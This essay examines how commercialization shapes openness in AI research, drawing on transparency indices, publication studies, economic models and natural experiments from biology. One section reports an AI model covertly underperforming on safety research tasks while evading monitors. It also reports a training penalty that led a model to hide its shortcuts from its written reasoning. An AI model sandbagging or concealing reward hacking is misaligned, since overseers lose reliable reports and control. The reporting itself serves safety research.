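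Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, later co-led its research on controlling AI more capable than people, and left in 2024 to start another company. Several of OpenAI's safety researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which later tested GPT-4. These people are well known, so their choices may not be typical, and less prominent researchers might find it harder to start an organization.

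Christiano's move and Leike's have very different consequences for safety norms. An evaluator at an independent nonprofit can judge a company without working for it, while a researcher who joins a rival exchanges one employer's confidentiality rules for another's. Payroll statistics that sort employers only into universities and "industry" would count both moves the same way. A better classification would separate frontier AI companies from nonprofits and government bodies.

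### The case for moving and the case against

The practical argument for joining a company is access. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some dangers may appear only in highly capable models, so safety researchers need such models to study. Liang and colleagues note that companies also have the computing power and data that modern AI research depends on. In 2022 they counted 25 leading models from industry teams and two from academic ones. The argument is strong for research on a frontier model's internal workings or on how to train it differently, but weaker for work that outsiders could do if companies gave them access.

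Another argument is that people who care about safety may be able to improve a company's decisions from inside. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has told its readers this, though it also warns that some jobs at these companies could do harm by speeding up dangerous AI. Career records can't settle whether researchers have this influence, because they show that a researcher worked at a company when it made a decision, but not whether the researcher influenced it.

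The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), first published in *Nature*, that the loss of researchers to companies threatens universities' role as a source of independent critique and ethical scrutiny. They want universities to compete by offering intellectual freedom and protection from corporate and political interference. This offer has some appeal, since researchers accept lower pay for jobs that let them publish. Akcigit and colleagues add that universities are well placed to do long-term research on safety, which companies may neglect. One reader of Schneier's blog, who had left an elite university for a large industrial laboratory, replied that researchers there cooperated better than the academics had.

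The arguments for moving are about what one researcher can achieve, while the argument against is mostly about what the field loses when many move. A researcher may be right that one more outside critic would change little and that access to a frontier model would help a great deal. But if nearly everyone reasons this way, few people without a stake in the companies will understand their models well enough to judge them. Berg had the same worry about fields dominated by corporate scientists.

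Public models could ease the choice. Schneier and Sanders point to Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities built with the national supercomputing centre. Its weights, training data and development process are open, so anyone can study it without joining a company. But its makers did not try to match the frontier companies, so studying it can't reveal hazards that appear only in the most capable models.

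## What AI companies publish and what they withhold: counts of papers and disclosures

AI researchers who join companies go on to publish far fewer papers than those who stay in universities. Yet published papers have become more open. Between 2014 and 2024, the proportion of papers at leading AI conferences that shared both code and data rose from 11% to 64%. But the companies that train the most capable models have disclosed little about how they make them, and by one measure less than before. The findings on papers and on company disclosure seem at first to conflict, since both concern the norm of sharing results so that others can check them.

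### Code and data at AI conferences

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five conferences. It used one of Google's language models to answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the paper linked to code. In a hand check of 160 papers, the model's answers about code and data were right more than 90% of the time.

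Among papers that reported experiments, the share with neither code nor open data fell steadily from 29% to 4%. From 2019 the conferences asked authors to fill in checklists about such details, but sharing was already rising and the checklists did not measurably speed it up. In biology, access to data improved after the NIH and the journals imposed rules, while AI researchers seem to have changed their habits with less compulsion.

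The 64% overstates how much data authors shared, because a paper that used a well-known public dataset counted as having open data even if its authors shared none of their own. Code sharing changed more clearly, rising from 13% of papers in 2014 to 69% in 2024. But the model recorded only whether a paper mentioned a link, and nobody checked whether the code was complete. Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers with reproducible results rose from 28% to 64%. That estimate is rough because it relies on an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that had code and data, and five of fifteen that had only data.

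Papers with at least one industry author documented their experiments less fully than academic papers until 2017 and slightly more fully from 2018, but the difference over the whole decade was small enough to be due to chance. Industry's share of the papers peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, though it stayed above its 2014 level. The fall does not prove that companies published fewer papers, because the five conferences accepted twice as many papers in 2024 as in 2020. Industry's share would have had to more than halve over those years for its number of papers to fall.

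### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The evidence on disclosure comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a project that scores companies on what they reveal about their main model. A company earns a point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that went into the model (such as data, computing power and cost), 30 cover the model itself (including its risks and safeguards) and 36 cover its use and effects. Companies can contest their scores before publication.

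| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public information collected by the index team | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports submitted by the companies | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; the team compiled the other six | 40.7 |

The average fell after 2024, but the 2024 and 2025 figures are not directly comparable. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025, a change that Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, also asks readers to keep in mind. The team also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time in 2025, and none of them raised the average. The 2024 average was unusually high because companies had released new information in reports they wrote for the index. Companies that write their own reports tend to score better, and Anthropic was among the six that did not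 submit one in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

Changes in individual companies' scores are stronger evidence. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. New criteria alone are unlikely to explain such unequal losses. Among the six companies included in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-last in 2025. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. In 2024, AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it withheld both in 2025.

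Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the models' effects. Most published some results of tests for dangerous abilities, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

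Safety concerns can explain little of this secrecy. Nobody could build a weapon from knowing how much electricity a training run used, though a rival could use the figure to estimate a company's computing budget. Companies may also keep training data secret because they fear lawsuits. Authors and publishers have sued AI developers over copyright, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

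IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may want to know what they are buying, and it does not compete to build the most capable model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

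Outsiders can use a model's released weights to test how it behaves, but not to check how its makers produced it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all released weights but still averaged about 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

The index covers 2025 and scored OpenAI on o3, Google on Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic on Claude 4. Newer models have since replaced all three. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores.

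### How the literature can open up while important work leaves it

The conference papers and the index measure different things, and an invented example shows how the two findings fit together. Suppose universities publish 80 papers a year, half of which share code and data. Companies publish 20 papers. Ten are routine, and half of those share code and data. The other ten are about the companies' best models, and none of those do. The next year, companies stop publishing the papers about their best models, and nothing else changes.

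| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| University papers that share | 40 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Routine company papers that share | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Company papers on their best models that share | 0 of 10 | None published |
| **All papers that share** | **45 of 100 (45%)** | **45 of 90 (50%)** |
| Company papers that share | 5 of 20 (25%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Companies' share of all papers | 20% | 11% |

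In the example, openness has risen, companies have caught up with universities, and industry's share has fallen, as Coakley and colleagues also found. Yet nobody in the example has shared anything new, and the ten papers that outsiders most needed no longer appear.

Withdrawal on this scale could not have produced most of the increase, because raising the sharing rate from 11% to 64% only by removing papers would have required more than four fifths of the literature to disappear. Most of the rise therefore reflects a real change in what authors do. Withdrawal is a better explanation for the change among industry papers. Coakley and colleagues offer a version of this explanation, suggesting that the company papers still reaching conferences may be essentially academic work, or may use code and data that no longer give the company a competitive advantage.

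*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found a similar peak in company funding, based on the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers at ten conferences. The share of papers that credited company money rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The true figures are higher, because authors sometimes leave funders out. Gnewuch and Ruas think companies were moving to their own channels. For example, Meta released its report on the LLaMA model as a preprint, and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its website. They also mention the pandemic and cost-cutting as possible causes of the decline. Their data stop in 2022, just as ChatGPT's release intensified competition, so they can't show how that competition affected publishing.

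Companies can skip conferences because people read their work anyway. From 2018 to 2022, the median company-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funder. In the study's figures, papers in all three groups cite their own group more than one would expect. This tendency is weakest among company-funded papers, although the study calls company-funded research insular because of it.

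Houssard found the same reduced need for formal publication among papers with public code. About 23% of purely academic preprints went on to full publication, compared with 14% of those by mixed teams and 5% of those by purely industrial teams. Mixed teams also chose topics much as industrial teams did. University researchers who work with companies may be picking up a habit of releasing results without peer review, though companies may choose partners who already work that way. Because the sample included only papers with public code, these differences show how researchers publish but not what they keep secret.

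### Google DeepMind's publication delays

Google is the best-known example of a company restricting its researchers' papers. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design later used by ChatGPT and most of its rivals. By 2023, according to DP Tribune, citing the Washington Post, Google had a new policy of releasing AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products.

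In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the laboratory now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper deserved publication. One researcher there said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

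A six-month delay is at least twice as long as the 30 to 90 days that companies commonly asked of the university biologists they sponsored. It is also worse for readers in AI, because a newer model may have replaced the one in the paper by the time the paper comes out. But a delay does end, and readers can then check the results.

Selective suppression does more damage. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also told the Financial Times that the company had held back work showing its own models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If this is right, the published comparisons make Google's models look better than they are. It is unknown whether any of the weaknesses were dangerous, but if some were, withholding them also broke the norm of reporting hazards.

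These accounts come from current and former staff, most of them unnamed. A count of papers partly supports them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities have no products to protect in this way, so part of the drop probably has another cause, such as a lag before papers enter the database.

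Google may have lost some staff because of its secrecy. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis by the research firm Zeki, whose researchers think the stricter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish. A quarter of those who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic. But Anthropic also keeps much about its models confidential, so freedom to publish is unlikely to be the main reason they chose it.

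### What the published safety research covers

Companies that keep their methods secret may still publish safety research, which they have some reason to share. Strauss and colleagues counted safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI, they found 1,178 on safety and reliability, of which 795 came from universities and 383 from companies.

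Safety made up a slightly larger share of published work at companies (16%) than at universities (12%), according to Strauss and colleagues, who divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each received more citations for safety work than any of the six universities.

The company papers concentrated on models before release. Most dealt with alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend) or with testing and evaluation. Few examined what happens once millions of people use a product. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers, safety-related or not, mentioned any of them (about 67 of 1,527 after dividing credit). The companies had about eight papers on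 misinformation and six on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion. No paper from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of this gap, since a company that publishes evidence of harm to its users gives material to regulators and to lawyers who may sue it. That explanation is incomplete, because universities sell no chatbots and yet only 6% of their papers covered the same subjects. One likely reason is that companies rarely let outsiders see records of how people use their products, so commercial secrecy would limit university research as well. Strauss and colleagues also point to a widespread concern with catastrophic risks, which leads researchers in both companies and universities to study the model rather than its everyday use. The norm of containing unknown hazards also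 calls for studying hazards before release, so the prominence of this work is not in itself a sign of neglect.

The method probably misses some relevant papers. The search for medical work, for example, used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", which a paper on diagnosis might not use in its abstract. The count also leaves out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's tests and risks. Frontier AI companies publish much of their safety information there, so a count of papers understates how much they report.

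### Unflattering findings that companies published

Companies sometimes publish safety findings that make them look bad. In November 2026 OpenAI released *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report on its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research on making AI more capable, but about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. The model did not say it was holding back. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and the company said it had not found the exact cause.

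A month earlier, Google had described a mistake of its own in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied that penalty to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty made shortcuts harder to detect but did not necessarily make them rarer.

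Neither company had an obvious commercial reason to publish its finding. OpenAI's could worry customers who rely on its models to do honest work, and Google's showed that its training process had gone wrong. Both reports were useful to rivals, who can now look for the same problems. The reports are good evidence that the norm of reporting hazards still holds inside these companies.

The norm of publishing unwelcome findings survives better than the norm of letting others check them. Outsiders can give GPT-6 Astra their own tasks and see whether its performance differs, but they can't examine how the gap grew during training. Nobody outside Google can repeat its training run. Google staff also said in 2025 that the company held back papers showing its models as weaker. One possible explanation for disclosing safety flaws but withholding poor comparisons is that a flaw in safety training probably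 exists at every laboratory, so admitting it puts a company at little disadvantage, whereas a poor result in a comparison sends customers to a rival. Two reports are too few to test this explanation, and they can't show what proportion of its unwelcome findings either company publishes.

### Why patents permit publication and trade secrets do not

Biotechnology companies faced strong competition too, but patents made it safer for them to publish once they had applied. A patent application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to repeat it, so a scientific paper published afterwards gives away little more. A rival who reads the paper will still need a licence if the patent office grants the claims. Publishing may even help the company, since papers attract scientists and investors. Publishing before applying is riskier, because American law allows a year between publication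 and application but many countries do not. Companies therefore usually file first and publish soon afterwards.

A trade secret has no such turning point, because the law protects it from theft only while its owner keeps it confidential. Once a paper reveals it, anyone may use it, so the owner can publish safely only when the knowledge has lost its commercial value. This fits Coakley and colleagues' suggestion that companies share what no longer gives them an edge.

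AI companies hold patents, but these do little to protect how they train frontier models. A rival can use a patented training method inside its own data centre and sell only the model's answers, so the owner may never learn of the infringement. A biotechnology company, by contrast, sells the protein itself and has to tell regulators how it makes it. Patent offices usually take 18 months to publish an application, by which time an AI method may be out of date. Companies also cannot patent a collection of training data.

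The difference in law explains much of why star biologists published more while they worked with companies, whereas AI researchers who joined companies published less. But industry-funded biologists also kept trade secrets and delayed papers. Patents disclose how to make a product but not necessarily whether it is safe, and drug companies with secure patents have still suppressed studies that found their products harmful or useless. OpenAI and Google did nearly the reverse in their recent reports, describing a hazard while withholding most of the method.

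### Work that no count can include

Studies of publications can count only what somebody chose to release. A company that completes 100 safety studies and publishes 20 looks the same in a database as one that completes only 20 and publishes them all. Citation counts don't reveal the missing 80, because nobody can cite an unpublished study. The Transparency Index reveals some of what companies withhold, since it lists in advance what a company could disclose and records the gaps. But it can cover only the kinds of information that its designers already know exist, so it would not reveal an internal experiment that nobody outside had heard of.

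Outsiders usually learn of withheld work when the company announces the decision, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and GPT-4, or when employees talk. Miserocchi and colleagues used career records to estimate the number of missing papers, but their estimate includes both papers a company blocked and papers nobody wrote because the researcher was building a product. Outside evaluators see some unpublished material, but Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI, citing trade secrets, have sought considerable control over what evaluators may publish.

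Medicine partly addresses the problem of withheld results by requiring companies to register most clinical trials of new drugs at about the time they begin, so anyone can later look for trials whose results were never published. AI has no comparable register of safety tests. A company could start one by listing each test when it begins and reporting each year how many papers its reviewers delayed or stopped, and why, without revealing any methods.

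## Does commercialization cause secrecy? Models and natural experiments

Biologists with industry funding kept more trade secrets than their colleagues, and AI researchers published less after they joined companies. Neither pattern proves that the prospect of profit made anyone more secretive, because companies may choose people and projects that would have been secretive anyway. Some economists address this problem by building models to work out how people would behave under certain assumptions. Others look for natural experiments, which are events outside the researchers' control that change conditions for some people but not others, and estimate the effect by comparing the two groups.

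### Rewards for being first and rewards for secrecy

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* that scientific and technological research differ in how urgently researchers want to disclose what they find. They criticized the usual distinctions, such as that science is more abstract or less practical.

David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, explains the incentives behind this difference. An employer can check that a scientist turns up at the laboratory, but not how well he thinks, so the employer has to reward results. A second ton of coal is worth as much as the first, but a second paper reporting the same finding is worth far less. Science therefore gives credit to whoever was first, and a scientist can establish that he was first only by disclosing the finding. A basic salary, often tied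 to teaching, protects him if his research fails. Ambitious scientists therefore publish quickly out of self-interest, so Merton's norm of communal sharing does not depend on their generosity.

A company can profit from a finding only while its rivals cannot freely use it, so it needs a patent or secrecy. A scientist who would hurry to publish at a university therefore has a reason to wait at a company. David thinks society needs both open science, which adds to knowledge faster, and commercial research, which turns more of that knowledge into products. In *On Institutions that Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1997) similarly distinguish science, where priority rewards disclosure, from technology, where property rights reward ownership.

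The contrast explains why scientists publish finished results better than it explains everyday sharing. A scientist racing for priority has reason to hide unfinished work from rivals, and David acknowledges that such races discourage scientists from sharing raw data and documenting it properly. *For Money or Glory?*, a study of university scientists, attributes increased secrecy to a combination of commercial ties and scientific competition.

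Dasgupta and David's account has consequences for safety, though they were not writing about it. An academic who discovers a danger can earn credit by publishing it, while a company that discovers a danger in its own product may lose sales. Neither system rewards anyone for pausing. Through her restraint in 1972, Mertz lost scientific credit as well as a share in the patent. Competition for priority would threaten the norm of pausing even in a field without companies.

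### What scientists pay for freedom

If scientists value openness, a company that restricts it should have to pay them more. The economist Scott Stern tested this in 2004 by comparing the job offers each new PhD biologist received, so differences in ability could not distort the result. Jobs that gave scientists some freedom to pursue their own research, or encouraged them to publish it, paid substantially less. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) puts the difference at roughly 20 to 30% of salary.

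That figure probably understates how much scientists in general value their freedom, because it comes from people who were willing to consider both kinds of job and excludes those who would never work for a company. It also combines the freedom to choose a topic with the freedom to publish, so it does not measure the value of openness alone.

Payroll records show that the pay gap between industry and universities is far larger among the best-paid AI researchers. Much of the gap must have other causes, including differences between the people in each group. But it suggests that frontier AI companies can easily afford to compensate a researcher who would rather publish.

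### When companies take over a line of research

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein built a model on this taste for freedom to study when an idea should move from a university to a company. In their model, a line of research has a fixed number of stages. Each stage must succeed before the next can begin, and only the last produces anything to sell. At every stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which may succeed, or an alternative that he may find more interesting but that cannot complete the stage.

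The two employers differ in who decides. A university lets the scientist choose, so he takes the practical approach only some of the time. A company always makes him take it, but has to pay him extra because he may dislike it. In symbols, let *V* be the value of completing the current stage, *p* the chance that the practical approach succeeds, and *a* the chance that an academic prefers it. The expected value of the stage is then:

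- in a university: *a* × *p* × *V*, minus the academic wage;
- in a company: *p* × *V*, minus the academic wage and the industry premium.

Suppose the final product is worth 100, the practical approach succeeds half the time, and academics choose it 60% of the time. The academic wage is 5 and the industry premium is 15, so a company pays 20. The calculation has to start from the last stage, a method called backward induction, because the value of completing an earlier stage is the value of the next one.

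| Stage | Value of completing it | In a university | In a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 100 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 5 = **25** | 0.5 × 100 − 20 = **30** |
| Next to last | 30 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 − 5 = **4** | 0.5 × 30 − 20 = **−5** |

At either stage, choosing the university over the company saves 15 in wages but lowers the chance of success from 50% to 30%. Success at the last stage is worth 100, so the lower chance costs 20 on average, and the company is the better choice. Success at the stage before is worth only 30, so the lower chance costs 6, and the university is better. If the line had another stage before these two, it would lose 3.8 on average even at a university, so nobody looking only at expected value would fund it.

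The premium of 15 compensates scientists for the 40% of cases in which they must take an approach they dislike, which works out to 37.5 per case. In general, a company is the better employer when the chance of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds 37.5. That product is 50 at the last stage and 15 at the one before. Because the value of success rises as a line of research nears completion, moving research from a company back to a university never makes sense in the model.

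An idea can also move from a university to a company too early. If the final product were worth 130 instead of 100, the next-to-last stage would be worth 2.5 to a company and 8.5 in a university. A company would then be willing to buy the idea even though it would be worth more if it stayed in the university. In this simple version, the early sale raises the chance of getting a product, because the company keeps its scientist on the practical approach, but the labour costs too much.

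When Aghion and colleagues then let employers decide how many scientists to hire, an early sale can make success less likely. In their example of an eight-stage research line, the best policy leaves three stages in universities and gives a 7.8% chance of a product. Selling the idea after one stage lowers the chance to 4.4%, because the company hires only about two people for the second stage. The example exaggerates the benefit of universities, since it assumes that academics cost nothing and that a university can hire as many as it likes.

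In another version of the model, the alternative approach can start new lines of research. A company ignores these because they are too far from a product, so its ideas lead to fewer and less varied new ones. As suggestive evidence, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its main line of business.

In the model, companies take over research earlier when the final prize is larger. This helps explain one difference between molecular biology and AI, where companies now do fundamental research that universities used to do. But the model cannot show that commercialization causes secrecy, because it assumes that academics publish and that an academic who sells an idea promises not to share it.

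The model also assumes that a product can be worthless but not harmful, and that no experiment can hurt anyone. If there were a hazard, a manager would think that a scientist who wanted to stop and investigate a strange result was neglecting the practical approach. In another extension of the model, managers must put in effort to learn enough to give orders, and they put in more as the product gets closer to launch. Scientists would then have the least freedom just before launch, when a late warning matters most. Yet a manager's authority could also protect the public. If an accident would cost the company more than a delay, she would order safety tests even if her scientists found them dull. The outcome would depend largely on whether the company had to pay for the harm.

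### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the hazard at the centre. They wrote the paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, several years before AI companies began racing to release chatbots. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum.
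2. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. With an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

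The maximum capability measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If it is high, teams usually differ so much in skill that taking more risk seldom changes which team wins.

The model predicts the safety levels at a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level. Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own, and that all teams choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by the maximum capability. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level multiplied by enmity. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, and the chance of that is one divided by the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level equals the maximum capability divided by the product of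 enmity and the number of teams. If that result is more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With the maximum capability set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
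| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity increase the danger, as one would expect. Surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. When nobody knows who is ahead, every team behaves like an average one. There are exceptions. If skill matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. Adding teams lowers the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

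The information in this model is about who is ahead. The model doesn't cover sharing the results of safety tests or methods for preventing accidents, so its result doesn't justify keeping those secret. When AI companies publish benchmark scores, they show rivals how close they are, which makes the race more dangerous in the model. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that ignorance of capabilities was a fair description of AI research, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. That description no longer fits companies that compare their models every few weeks.

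The model does not include profit directly. Profit could raise enmity, because losing a market hurts a company more than losing a race for priority hurts a university, and it could attract more teams. But the model has only one winner, while several AI companies earn large revenues at once. The model also assumes that precautions always reduce speed and that teams can't make agreements, and it leaves out customers, courts and regulators, who might all reward caution. Nobody has measured enmity or the importance of skill among real companies, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

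### Do patents discourage later research?

The natural experiments come from biology. They estimate how other scientists' work changed when someone gained or lost the right to restrict a result, which is a narrower question than secrecy. Such restrictions still bear on the norm of sharing results so that others can check them, because scientists who can't get a gene or a mouse can't easily repeat an experiment with it.

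Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, tested a fear that legal scholars had raised in the 1990s, that science would slow down if too many people owned pieces of basic knowledge, because each owner could block the next researcher. They found that 169 of 340 articles that appeared in *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999 described discoveries that scientists had also patented.

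Murray and Stern used a delay at the patent office, which on average granted the patent about three years after the article appeared. Each discovery was therefore public for a time before its patent was in force. They compared each article's yearly citations before and after the grant, using the unpatented articles to adjust for the usual rise and fall of citations as a paper ages. The yearly rate fell by 9 to 17% after the grant. In the version they published in 2007, the fall was about 10 to 20%.

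Several details support the idea that the patents themselves discouraged people. Citations fell further over time, and by the fourth year after the grant they were more than 25% below their earlier average. They also fell more when the patent cited many earlier patents, which suggests a crowded field with several owners to satisfy. The fall was clearest for articles without any company authors, perhaps because readers already expected companies to patent their discoveries and were more surprised when a university did.

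But citations are an imperfect measure of research. A scientist who avoids a patented method may continue the same project with another one, so the paper loses a citation even though little research is lost. Someone who uses the method without a licence has a reason not to mention it. Patented papers also started with more citations than the others, so their citations might have fallen faster even without patents. Murray and Stern checked this last possibility by comparing patented papers only with one another, using differences in how long the patent office took to grant the patents, and still found a fall in citations. They did not find a larger effect for patents on research tools, where critics of patenting had most expected one.

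Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams later found no average effect of human gene patents on later research or product development. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in applications that the patent office had refused. A refused application might cover a less promising gene, so they also used differences in how lenient patent examiners are. Applicants have little control over who examines their application, so luck can largely determine which of two similar genes is patented. Scientists published about as much on the patented genes as on the others, and companies were about as likely to use them in clinical trials and diagnostic tests.

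This is stronger evidence about gene patents than a change in citations, because it comes closer to random assignment and measures research on the gene instead of references to one paper. An average effect of zero could still hide harm in particular cases. The study tests the effect of ownership rather than secrecy, because the patent office publishes most applications whether or not it approves them, so scientists could read about the genes in both groups.

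### Mice and genes under contract

Owners seem to have discouraged more research when they controlled access to the research material itself. In the early 1980s Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart of Harvard put a cancer gene into mouse embryos and produced a mouse that readily developed tumours. Harvard received a broad patent on the "Oncomouse", as it became known, in 1988. The chemical company DuPont, which had helped fund Leder's laboratory, held the exclusive licence. According to Murray and Stern, DuPont enforced its rights aggressively. It demanded a share in whatever scientists discovered with the mouse and wanted to review their publications. Even scientists with no industry funding could therefore need a company's consent because they studied this mouse.

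DuPont also controlled Cre-lox, a technique for switching off a gene in selected tissues. According to lecture slides from the Collège de France, before 1998 scientists could not share Cre-lox mice without a costly licence, and the Jackson Laboratory, the main American supplier of research mice, did not distribute them. The NIH then signed agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in 1998 and on Oncomice in 1999. Before the agreements, academic researchers needed expensive licences and had to report to DuPont every year. Afterwards, according to the American Economic Association, they filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee.

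In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Murray, Aghion and colleagues treated the agreements as a natural experiment. They compared citations to the papers that first described the affected mice with citations to the papers that first described mice made by other techniques, before and after the agreements. Research on the affected mice increased significantly. Williams, describing an earlier version of the study, puts the increase in citations at 20 to 40%.

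The additional research was also more varied, as the model of Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein had predicted. Papers appeared in a wider range of journals and used new keywords. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Of mice and academics*, most of the new citations came from researchers who had not cited the mouse before. Scientists did not create fewer new kinds of mice after the agreements. This is weak evidence against the general argument that people will stop inventing without strong patents, because most of these mice came from academics who had other reasons to make them. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues had expected this division of labour in mouse genetics in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, with company researchers working close to a product and academics pursuing longer lines of research.

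The NIH chose to negotiate over mouse techniques that many scientists wanted, so research using them might have grown faster than other mouse research even without an agreement. The agreements also removed legal demands, lowered the price and made delivery easier at the same time, so the study can't separate the effect of reducing fear of DuPont's lawyers from the effect of making the mice easier to obtain.

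The sequencing of the human genome provides a test with genes instead of animals. The Human Genome Project, a public effort, began decoding human DNA in 1990. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, began its own sequencing in 1999 and stopped in 2001 with an incomplete draft. That draft included some genes that the public one did not yet have. Anyone could view them on Celera's website or order a free DVD, but the company charged firms substantial fees for the data and required a licence for any commercial discovery. These contractual restrictions ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it. The project had sequenced all of these genes by 2003.

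Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed 27,882 genes, of which Celera had held 1,682. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered a diagnostic test for about 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

The public project may have sequenced the most interesting genes first and left Celera with less interesting ones. Williams therefore also checked whether research on a gene increased after Celera lost control of it, and whether genes Celera had held longer attracted less research than genes it had held briefly. The second check is fairly convincing because, among the Celera genes, signs of a gene's value did not predict when the public project would sequence it. Across her tests, Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product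 development by about 20 to 30%.

A drop in publications alone could have meant that companies were doing the same research and keeping it secret. But a laboratory that sells a test has to advertise it, so the shortage of tests suggests that some of the research was never done. The gap was still visible in 2009, even though the restrictions lasted at most two years and everyone knew they would end.

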